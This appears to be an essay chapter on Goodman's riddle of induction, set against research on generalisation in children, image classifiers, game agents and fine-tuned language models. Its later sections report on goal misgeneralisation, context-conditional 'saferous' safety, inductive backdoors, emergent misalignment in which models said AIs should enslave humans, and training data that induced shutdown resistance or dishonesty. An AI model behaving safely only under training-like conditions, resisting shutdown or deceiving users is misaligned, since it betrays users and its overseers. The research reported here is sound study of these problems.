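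The size principle also depends on how the examples were collected. In the Arbital game, the player chooses which numbers to ask about. Someone who suspects that the concept is "primes" and asks mostly about primes will find mostly prime members because of that choice. The principle therefore doesn't apply, and "odd numbers" isn't penalised for being large.

### Learning what to expect of a new kind

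Some of these expectations must come from experience, since people are not born with a prior about computer programs or dog breeds. Goodman suggested how with his example of bags of marbles, and children seem to learn in a similar way. Heit describes a study by Macario, Shipley and Billman (1990) in which four-year-olds saw which objects two puppets liked. If the first puppet's objects were all blue and the children saw that the second liked one red object, they inferred that the rest of the second puppet's objects would be red. If the first puppet's objects varied in shape, the children expected the second's to vary in shape too.

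Children can also learn from a few related facts that a property has a narrow range. Heit reports that when Waxman and colleagues (1997) told young children something about a collie, they usually extended it to other dogs. The researchers then taught children that one breed finds birds and another pulls sleds. When these children heard that a third breed helps to look after sheep, they tended not to extend that property to other breeds.

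We can calculate how strong this effect should be in a simple case. Suppose that either every bag of marbles is *uniform* (all red or all blue, with equal chances) or every bag is *mixed* (each marble is red or blue with equal chances, independently of the others), and that we think these two overhypotheses equally likely.

1. We empty a bag of four marbles and all of them are red. The probability of this is 1/2 if bags are uniform and 1/16 if they are mixed, so the observation favours "uniform" by 8 to 1.
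2. Two more bags, one all blue and one all red, raise this to 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1.
3. We draw one red marble from a fourth bag. The next marble from that bag is now red with a probability of about 99.9%. Without the first three bags it would have been 75%.

Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum published a more flexible model of this kind in 2007. It considers every degree of uniformity between the two options, not just the options themselves. They also applied it to children's habit of extending new nouns to things of the same shape. Linda Smith and colleagues had taught toddlers names for four invented categories whose members matched in shape but not in colour or texture, and the toddlers then extended other new names by shape. The model learned the same preference from descriptions of similar objects.

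This is an advance on assuming a preference for shape, but the model has to start with the objects sorted into categories, a list of ways they might be alike, and a prior over degrees of uniformity. If that list contains Ullian's "schmolor" in place of colour, the model will give just as much weight to the hypothesis that bags are uniform in schmolor. After one green marble is drawn from a new bag before t, it will predict that marbles drawn from that bag after t will be blue.

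### Being told how far a property extends

People learn what a kind is like from what others tell them as well as from examples. In 2002, Susan Gelman and colleagues told participants that all bears, some bears or simply "bears" had an unfamiliar property, then showed them a picture of one bear and asked whether it had the property. Adults and children from the age of four were most willing to say yes after "all", less willing after "bears" and least willing after "some". Linguists call the sentence about "bears" a *generic*. A generic allows exceptions but presents the property as typical of the kind.

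In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated the experiment with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. They first tested whether ten models could recognise the objects reliably and answer simple questions about "all" and "some". Only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL passed. The main test used 100 categories, half of them animate, and ten made-up properties such as being "daxable". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no".

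Both models generalised most from "all" statements, less from generics and least from "some" statements, as people do, with or without pictures. Generics had less effect for inanimate things than for animals, a difference nobody seems to have tested in people. In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, "every bear" was represented much like "all bears" and "certain bears" much like "some bears", so the models were not just reacting to particular words. The researchers haven't shown that these representations cause the answers, and they compared the models only with the published human results, not with new participants.

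A learner can tell from a generic statement, but not from five example burritos, that someone else already projects the property across the kind. The statement doesn't specify which things the property word is true of.

### When people agree and are wrong

A shared preference for a predicate can still mislead people. Heit describes experiments by Susan Carey in which she told children that a person has a spleen. Children of six and under tended to conclude correctly that dogs have spleens, but also wrongly that bees do. They were much less willing to project a fact about dogs to people. Young children seem to treat humans as the standard animal, and they lose this habit as they learn more biology.

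Adults don't all agree either. American students usually think that a disease found in two very different species is more likely to affect a third than one found in two similar species. Heit reports that Itzaj adults in Guatemala did not generally follow this rule, and sometimes preferred the pair of similar species. One of them, told that two kinds of tall palm had a disease, said that the shorter palms below would easily catch it. The Itzaj knew how diseases spread among local trees, so it would be odd to call this answer a mistake. They did prefer varied evidence when asked whether to inspect two cobs from one bag of corn or one from each of two bags.

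Whether agreement is enough depends on what the learner is trying to find out. When the learner is guessing which numbers another person has in mind, the right answer is whatever that person means, so sharing their sense of what is simple gives the learner most of what they need. Agreement is not enough to establish whether a new element burns green or a burrito is safe, because those facts do not depend on what anyone has in mind.

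## Experiments on image classifiers and game-playing agents

People who play the number game usually agree on which guesses are natural, but a machine that learns from scratch may generalize differently. To find out how it generalizes, researchers train it only on examples where two predicates agree, then test it on cases where they disagree.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a case in which every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so a classifier could learn to sort by animal or by background.

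| Photograph | In the training set? | Answer if it sorts by animal | Answer if it sorts by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow |

The background rule is like "grue" because it fits every example but gives the wrong answer in other cases. Unlike "grue", it uses only ordinary words, so nobody could reject it for mentioning a date. The cases needed to test it are also available now, unlike emeralds from after t.

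*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures the overlap by the *spurious ratio*, the proportion of cases on which the rival rule agrees with the intended one. Here the ratio is 1 in the training set and 0 in the bottom two rows. If "green" is the intended rule, "grue" is the rival, and all the gems are green or blue, the ratio is 1 for gems examined before t and 0 for the rest.

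More photographs of cows on grass would not reveal the classifier's inductive bias, but a cow on sand would.

### Texture and shape

In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two by repainting one picture in the texture of another. They tested convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers, that had been trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. When they gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, a widely used network called ResNet-50 assigned its highest probability, 63.9%, to "Indian elephant".

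The experiment used 1,280 of these mixed pictures, made from images of 160 objects and 48 textures that all four networks had recognised. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and between 17.2% and 42.9% for each of the other three networks.

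Texture had predicted the label well during training. A network that used only patches nine pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The extra information came from the researchers, who had decided that texture should not matter.

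Many people concluded that such networks generally classify by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed pictures biased the test towards that result. The repainting spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and also carried over colours and bits of outline. The human participants had clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports part of this criticism. Removing the texture from the background raised the networks' shape scores, although the objects' shapes had not changed.

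Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs and twenty people, who chose from category names rather than icons. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts its overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupts smaller shapes as well. A smoothing filter reduces texture. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

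| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, which learned from pictures and text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 relied most on small-scale shape, such as the contour of a part. The "textures" in the mixed pictures still contained those contours, so a network that relied on them could have seemed to rely on texture.

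However, removing a cue doesn't test what a learner does when two cues conflict. A learner might do well without texture and still follow texture when it disagrees with shape, and Goodman's problem is about such conflicts. So the new results change the explanation of the original experiment more than they overturn its findings. The shuffled squares also create artificial edges, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

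*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the original mixed pictures were hard to recognise. When networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they named the shape on average 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. The usual score also does not show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

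Kim and colleagues made 6,000 clearer pictures that isolate each cue as much as possible. They scored a network by where it ranked the correct label, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. ResNet-50's bias toward texture was 0.77 with the old pictures and 0.49 with the new ones, where 0.5 means no bias. Two newer families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were biased toward shape.

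By 2026, it was no longer fair to say that image classifiers in general rely on texture. Which features they rely on also depends on the images they are trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on different kinds of images, it relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Where an agent goes can show how it has generalised from its training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally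 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The failure can be hard to see in a raw score. A similar agent in the paper *CoinRun* (2023) learned from 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and an agent running to the end of a level will often hit the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because of its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

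When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

This is encouraging, because the agents extended the right goal well beyond the range of their examples. But once 2% of the levels separate the coin from the end, the reward in those levels shows which of the two is the goal, and the agent no longer faces Goodman's problem. The designers also have to know to vary the coin's position, just as they had to think of ricin to add a burrito containing it. And a little variation is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared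 across quite a large region.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the two goals don't coincide perfectly in training. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent needed every key to get the most reward. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless.

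A newer approach changes the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares agents that maximise their average reward with agents that minimise their largest *regret*, the gap between the best possible result in a level and the agent's own result. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the best possible average, so ordinary training may barely correct it. But it can lose the entire reward in that one level, so an agent that minimises its largest regret can't ignore the coin there.

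The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when an agent approximately maximises its average reward, but not when it approximately minimises its largest expected regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods need levels that separate the two goals, and correct rewards in those levels. If the coin is at the end of every level they can generate, running to the end causes no regret.

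### Features that people cannot see

In all these experiments, a person looking at the test case can tell what the machine did wrong. That is harder with *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to fool a classifier. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to notice led a network to label an image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. If the label y is 1 for one category and −1 for the other, the feature is useful when the average of

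y · f(x)

is above zero, because its sign then tends to match the label. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this second test is *non-robust*.

To find out whether non-robust features are enough for learning, the researchers built a training set whose labels all looked wrong:

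1. They took a picture of, say, a dog.
2. They changed it very slightly, so that a standard classifier called it a cat. People still saw a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat" and put it in the training set.
4. They did the same for the other categories, always moving each category to the same wrong label.
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

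Two rules fit this training set. A learner could go by what people see and conclude that "cat" means dog, or it could go by the invisible features of cats. The rules give different labels to an ordinary photograph of a cat, which has both the look and the invisible features of a cat, and only the second rule labels it "cat". The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 64.4% of the time on a simplified version of ImageNet. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, so that the visible features were useless rather than misleading, the scores rose to 63.3% and 87.9%. Classifiers trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

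These invisible features work on new photographs, unlike "grue" or the end of the level. A learner that projects them is often right, and people avoid them only because they can't see them. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They describe the problem as a mismatch between the geometry of the data and a notion of similarity that humans selected. Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure someone chose.

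Other researchers have questioned how alien the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test, under which the features are useful only if a network can learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs, and their experiment shows only that some invisible features are predictive.

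### Buckner's deeper riddle

Quine replied to Goodman that evolution had fitted our sense of similarity to the world. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this gives us some reason to trust the predicates we find natural, but no reason to distrust all the others. Machines might therefore give science a different starting point, with predicates our ancestors never needed.

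Buckner's main example is protein folding. AlphaFold, a deep learning system, beat the leading analytical models on 40 of 43 proteins when it first entered a prediction competition. Buckner speculates that such systems may rely on complicated patterns that are spread along the whole protein chain and that people cannot grasp. This raises the question of whether scientists should project predicates based on such patterns.

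Buckner argues that a feature's predictive success does not show that it belongs to the thing observed, because an *artefact*, something that the method of observation produces, can also predict well. A lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the light source, though the flare is not in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, and he had no auras anywhere else there. The aura was therefore a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

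We also can't dismiss a feature just because we can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Those contrasts may explain why a mating display succeeds.

He recommends that researchers investigate a doubtful feature by finding out which design choices in a network produce it, checking whether very different methods also detect it, and seeing what happens when they intervene on it. For example, medicine that stopped the migraine aura would leave the forest unchanged, but if altering a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

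These tests are sensible, and work on adversarial examples provides a little evidence of the second kind, since changes designed to fool one network often fool others with different architectures. But networks with similar training may share a bias. Several methods could also give the same answers in every case before t and all project "grue" afterwards. Buckner's tests are better at exposing the quirks of one method than at ruling out every grue-like predicate.

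He also accepts that what counts as an artefact depends on what the predictions are for, which someone has to specify. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so in that film they were part of the intended image.

### Keeping several hypotheses and choosing later

Designers can have a learner learn several predicates and choose between them afterwards, instead of hoping that it picks the right one. Lee and colleagues do this with a network that has two or more *heads*, each giving its own answer. Training makes every head fit the labelled examples. It also uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting, and pushes the heads to rely on different features there.

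Lee and colleagues make the heads' answers as close as possible to statistically independent, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. They measure dependence with *mutual information*, which compares the probability of each pair of answers with the product of their separate probabilities. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that calls every cow a camel and every camel a cow uses the same feature as one that gets them all right.

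Suppose the four kinds of cow and camel photograph are equally common among the unlabelled pictures. If one head sorts by animal and the other by background, each of the four possible pairs of answers has a probability of 1/4. This equals the product of the two answers' separate probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2, so the mutual information is zero. If the heads always agree or always contradict each other, only two pairs occur, each with a probability of 1/2, and the mutual information is one bit. The training penalises both constant agreement and constant contradiction.

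A person can then choose a head by labelling a few pictures on which the heads disagree, and one picture of a cow on sand could be enough. In one test, all the training pictures showed waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. The chosen head was right 82.4% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for a pair of ordinary networks. The method also beat two rival methods, using four labels from the new setting where they used 128.

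A person can sometimes choose between heads without labelling any new examples. Lee and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. A heat map of one training picture showed that one head was using the digit and the other was using the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the labels were about vehicles could pick the right head.

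The extra information here is a set of unlabelled cases on which the predicates differ, plus a few labels or a person's knowledge of what the labels mean. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents a similar method, and *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* finds that such methods are highly sensitive to which unlabelled cases they receive. If the new photographs also showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, there would be no useful cases on which the heads' predictions could differ. For burritos, the learner would need some poisoned ones and an instrument that detects the poison.

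The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong treats the problem as one of *concept extrapolation*, which his sequence of posts *Concept Extrapolation* defines as the skill of taking a concept from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. Armstrong thinks an AI system will always need this skill because training data is always insufficient. AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives two examples: extending the concept of mass after learning that the world follows special relativity, and deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Experiments can guide the extension of mass, but the hot dog decision depends much more on what people want the word to cover.

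Armstrong's approach has had some success with CoinRun. The *CoinRun* paper describes an agent that learned from the usual levels, with the coin at the end, then kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. It received no rewards in the new levels, yet it went back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, develop the idea for classifiers by having a system learn several concepts that all fit the training data but give different answers on some of the new, unlabelled cases. As with Lee and colleagues' method, the new cases help reveal the alternatives, but no label identifies the one people intended.

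### One learner and one pair of predicates

A test that distinguishes two predicates may fail to distinguish others. Langosco and colleagues' agents ignored the coin, but they could have been heading either to the right or for the tall wall that always stood next to the coin in training. The researchers therefore built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But its *critic*, the part of the program that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. So two parts of one program had learned different substitutes for the coin, which moving the coin could not have revealed.

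The result also depends on the particular learner. The four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested had all learned from ImageNet, yet one chose shape two and a half times as often as another. We also can't infer from a preference in one experiment what will happen with other predicates. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers had wanted lines or yellow things, and the training hadn't settled which. Training also leaves open whether a CoinRun agent that has learned to find the coin wherever it is should pursue the coin's colour or its shape, because both were the same in every level.

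## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

A language model that gives only safe answers in training may resemble the CoinRun agents, which reached every coin in training without learning to look for coins. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland illustrate this with "saferous", a term similar to "grue". An answer is saferous if it is "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people use the model.

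Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 safe answers, all to questions in English, and let E be "the question is in English". Every answer is also saferous. Training raises the probability of each example answer, but a model that is dangerous only in Welsh can give those answers the same probabilities as a model that is safe in every language, so both get the same training score. Adding one safe answer in Welsh to the examples would make their scores differ, but the developers would first have to notice that the model's safety might depend on language. Ebtekar and his co-authors suggest that most *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, work by making some such E false.

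### What pretraining might supply

A learner with no preferences would treat the two predicates equally, but a language model already favors some predicates over others before its safety training. Developers first *pretrain* it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Goodman held that a history of use makes "green" projectible, and pretraining text is the largest record of use that any learner has had. The hope is that a pretrained model already ranks predicates roughly as people do, so that a few examples are enough to pick out the kind we mean.

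This fits the mathematics of the previous sections. Ebtekar and his co-authors count a pretrained model's weights as information a learner can already look up, so "safe" would need only a short additional description, and "safe in English, dangerous in Welsh" would need a longer one.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect agreement that doesn't depend on vocabulary. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, and a wide range of learners will find them. For example, a litre of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarise almost everything about them that matters at a distance. Those quantities would help a learner predict the gas's behaviour even if it had never read any physics.

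Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell gave the idea a more exact form. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the parts of a system. A summary Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- The parts are independent of one another once we know Λ, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- We can still work out Λ if any one of the parts is missing.

The bias of a bent coin is an example of a natural latent. Once we know the bias, earlier tosses don't help us predict later ones, and we can estimate the bias about as well from 999 tosses as from 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two learners make the same predictions about the parts and each has a natural latent, each can work out the other's latent from its own, apart from small errors.

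But the proof assumes that the learners already make the same predictions. Someone who projects "green" and someone who projects "grue" agree about every emerald examined before t and disagree about the rest, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Someone also has to divide the system into parts. The image classifiers that learned from patterns invisible to people are some evidence that different learners can find different predicates useful.

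Even if the hypothesis is true, it explains why a learner has sensible concepts but not which of them the learner will apply. A model trained on millions of books has the concepts of a safe answer, an answer that sounds safe, and an answer that a cautious company would approve. The examples may fit all three.

### Old names for birds

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, tested what a model does with examples that fit more than one human concept. They took 208 bird species that appear under now-outdated names in John James Audubon's nineteenth-century *The Birds of America*. In each training example, a user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant replies with one of these names. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these examples, then asked it questions unrelated to birds.

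In about 60% of its answers, a model fine-tuned on old bird names behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Asked about recent inventions, for example, it named the electrical telegraph. Models trained the same way on modern bird names did not do this, so the cause was the age of the names, not the subject of birds or the style of the replies. In another experiment, training on former German names of cities now in other countries produced answers that suited early twentieth-century Germany.

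A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule and the model starts with three hypotheses about who is writing the assistant's replies.

| Writer | Starting probability | Chance of giving an old name each time | Starting probability × chance of ten old names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modern writer | nearly 1 | 1/100 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A nineteenth-century writer | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
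| A modern writer who uses old names for birds | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |

Ten examples effectively rule out the ordinary modern writer. The nineteenth-century writer and the modern writer who uses old-fashioned names for birds both fit the examples perfectly, so the first remains ten times as probable as the second. That ratio will be the same after 208 examples or a million, because the examples are all about birds, and the two writers differ only on other subjects. The ratio depends only on their starting probabilities, which come from pretraining. The nineteenth-century writer starts out more probable because, in most text, a person who routinely uses an obsolete name is also out of date about everything else.

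Betley and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the examples are much more likely to come from a nineteenth-century speaker than from a modern one, and that the model's earlier training makes the broad change easier to learn than one restricted to birds.

To judge whether a model made a mistake, Ebtekar and his co-authors suggest asking what an ideal learner with the same information would infer. If the ideal learner would also go wrong, the fault lies in the information. For example, a historian who received 208 replies from an unknown correspondent, all with names that went out of use long ago, might well guess that the correspondent was a Victorian. The historian would then be more surprised by a letter that mentioned the internet than by one that fit the period.

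### From insecure code to bad advice about everything

The best-known case of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On eight questions that they had selected, all unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

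In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. So "writes insecure code" cannot be the predicate that the original model generalised to other subjects. The examples that did cause misalignment showed an assistant betraying someone who trusted it, and a person shown those examples might also expect bad advice from that assistant on other matters.

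Two rules fit the original examples. One is "harm the user", and the other is "harm the user when writing code, and help otherwise". Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why models learn the first so much more readily, using a dataset of bad medical advice that also makes models generally misaligned. They first had to show that a model could learn the narrow rule at all. They did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

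loss = (loss on the medical examples) + λ × (change in the model's answers on other subjects)

With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then compared this narrow solution with the general one. For weight changes of the same size, the general solution fitted the medical examples better. It was also more robust to random noise added to those changes. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution.

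These results give a physical meaning to saying that one hypothesis is simpler than another for a particular learner. We can describe either rule in a few words of English, but learning the general one takes a smaller change to this model's weights. The measure depends on the model, as Goodman would have expected, because pretraining determines how large a change each rule requires.

Other researchers have had similar trouble finding narrow solutions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for one, but found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow examples as well and behaved better elsewhere. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when all of a model's layers are free to change, the more the model learns a behaviour in one subject, the more the behaviour spreads to a second. After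 a standard transformation of the rates, the relationship is close to a straight line, with about the same slope across model families and sizes for a given pair of subjects. Adjusting the usual training settings moves a model along this line, so it reduces the spread only when the model also learns the behaviour less well in the first subject.

Restricting which layers can change alters the slope, which was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training later layers could preserve the intended learning without spreading the unsafe behaviour. The model can therefore learn the narrow rule, but somebody has to decide that the behaviour should stay narrow and arrange the training accordingly.

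This is somewhat reassuring about "saferous". Like "saferous", the rule "harm the user in medicine, help otherwise" contains a condition that switches the behaviour, and ordinary training tends not to produce that rule. If training favours rules without exceptions in general, safe examples should usually teach "safe". But this tendency is not strong enough to rely on, since researchers have also trained models to change their behaviour when a particular phrase or date appears.

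Models can pick up such conditions by accident too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched several commercial models for behaviours that training had attached to the wrong contexts, such as rejecting a true statement because of the format of the question. If most training questions in some format contain a false claim, the rules "correct the user when the claim is false" and "correct the user when the question looks like this" agree on most of the examples. The search produced 75 prompts for this behaviour, of which 52% triggered it in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was looking for failures, these figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary use, but they show that the same format can mislead one model far more than another from the same company.

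### How predictable the spread is

If pretraining settles what a model will generalise, we should be able to predict this before fine-tuning begins. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested the idea by averaging the internal activity that the training prompts produced in the original model, then using each new prompt's distance from that average as a measure of similarity. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged about −0.72 across twelve settings and was negative in all of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

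Quine said that an animal needs a sense of which things are alike before it can learn anything. A language model has something close to this, which we can measure and use to make forecasts. But a correlation of −0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation, and the measure describes which prompts the model treats as similar without showing that we would endorse that similarity.

How a model generalises from a given set of examples can also change abruptly during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them all on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. The researchers conjecture that the internal representations this generalisation depends on may suddenly break or recover.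 If so, two models that have read almost the same text can still extend the same examples differently.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial setting in which researchers controlled all the training data, and varied how much of the pretraining data showed a "misaligned" version of each task. For a hard task, more of this data made the misaligned behaviour spread further after narrow fine-tuning. The spread, measured relative to how well the model had learned the behaviour in the trained subject, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, it stayed at roughly 0.3 whatever the proportion. So pretraining data sometimes influences what a model projects, as the entrenchment idea suggests.

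People's sense of what goes together can be a poor guide to how a model will generalize. Americans often associate the coasts with liberal politics and the South with conservative politics. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to support teams from the coasts and another to support teams from the South. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Instead, the two models gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions chosen in advance, with no clear lean in either direction. Both also gave some odd answers. Each occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model almost always chose 9, and each often rated its support for the immigration agency ICE at 0, where the original chose 5.

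A single failed prediction could be bad luck. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected enough cases to test people's predictions more systematically. They chose eight behaviours, including a nineteenth-century persona, resisting shutdown and acting distressed, and had programs search for training sets that would produce them. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each, and favoured ones that looked like ordinary training data and gave no hint of their effect. A model trained on one set of everyday questions, none related to distress, responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

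Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read some of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets caused more than one behaviour and any of these counted as correct. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86% on the same datasets.

Since the programs were searching for surprises, we can't use the collection to estimate how often ordinary training data has side effects. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But they also occur in commercial models. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset for teaching business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.

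### Kripke's "quus" as a test

In these experiments, nobody had told the model how far the behaviour should extend. In arithmetic, by contrast, everyone agrees on the answer to a sum nobody has done before. Even so, Kripke's sceptic could suggest that by "plus" a person had always meant "quus", which differs from addition once either number reaches 57.

One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 all along. The sceptic can ask how anyone knows this was a disposition to add and not to "quadd", since past answers fit both. Kripke's solution was that a community keeps correcting its members, and an answer is right if it survives this correction. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, point out that a language model taking a test has no such community, only a fixed list of questions whose correct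 answers somebody decided in advance. They argue that a high score on the list does not establish that the model has learned the rule.

Several models were fine-tuned on addition with numbers up to a certain length, then tested on longer numbers. The table shows how often the whole answer was correct.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
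|---|---|---|---|---|
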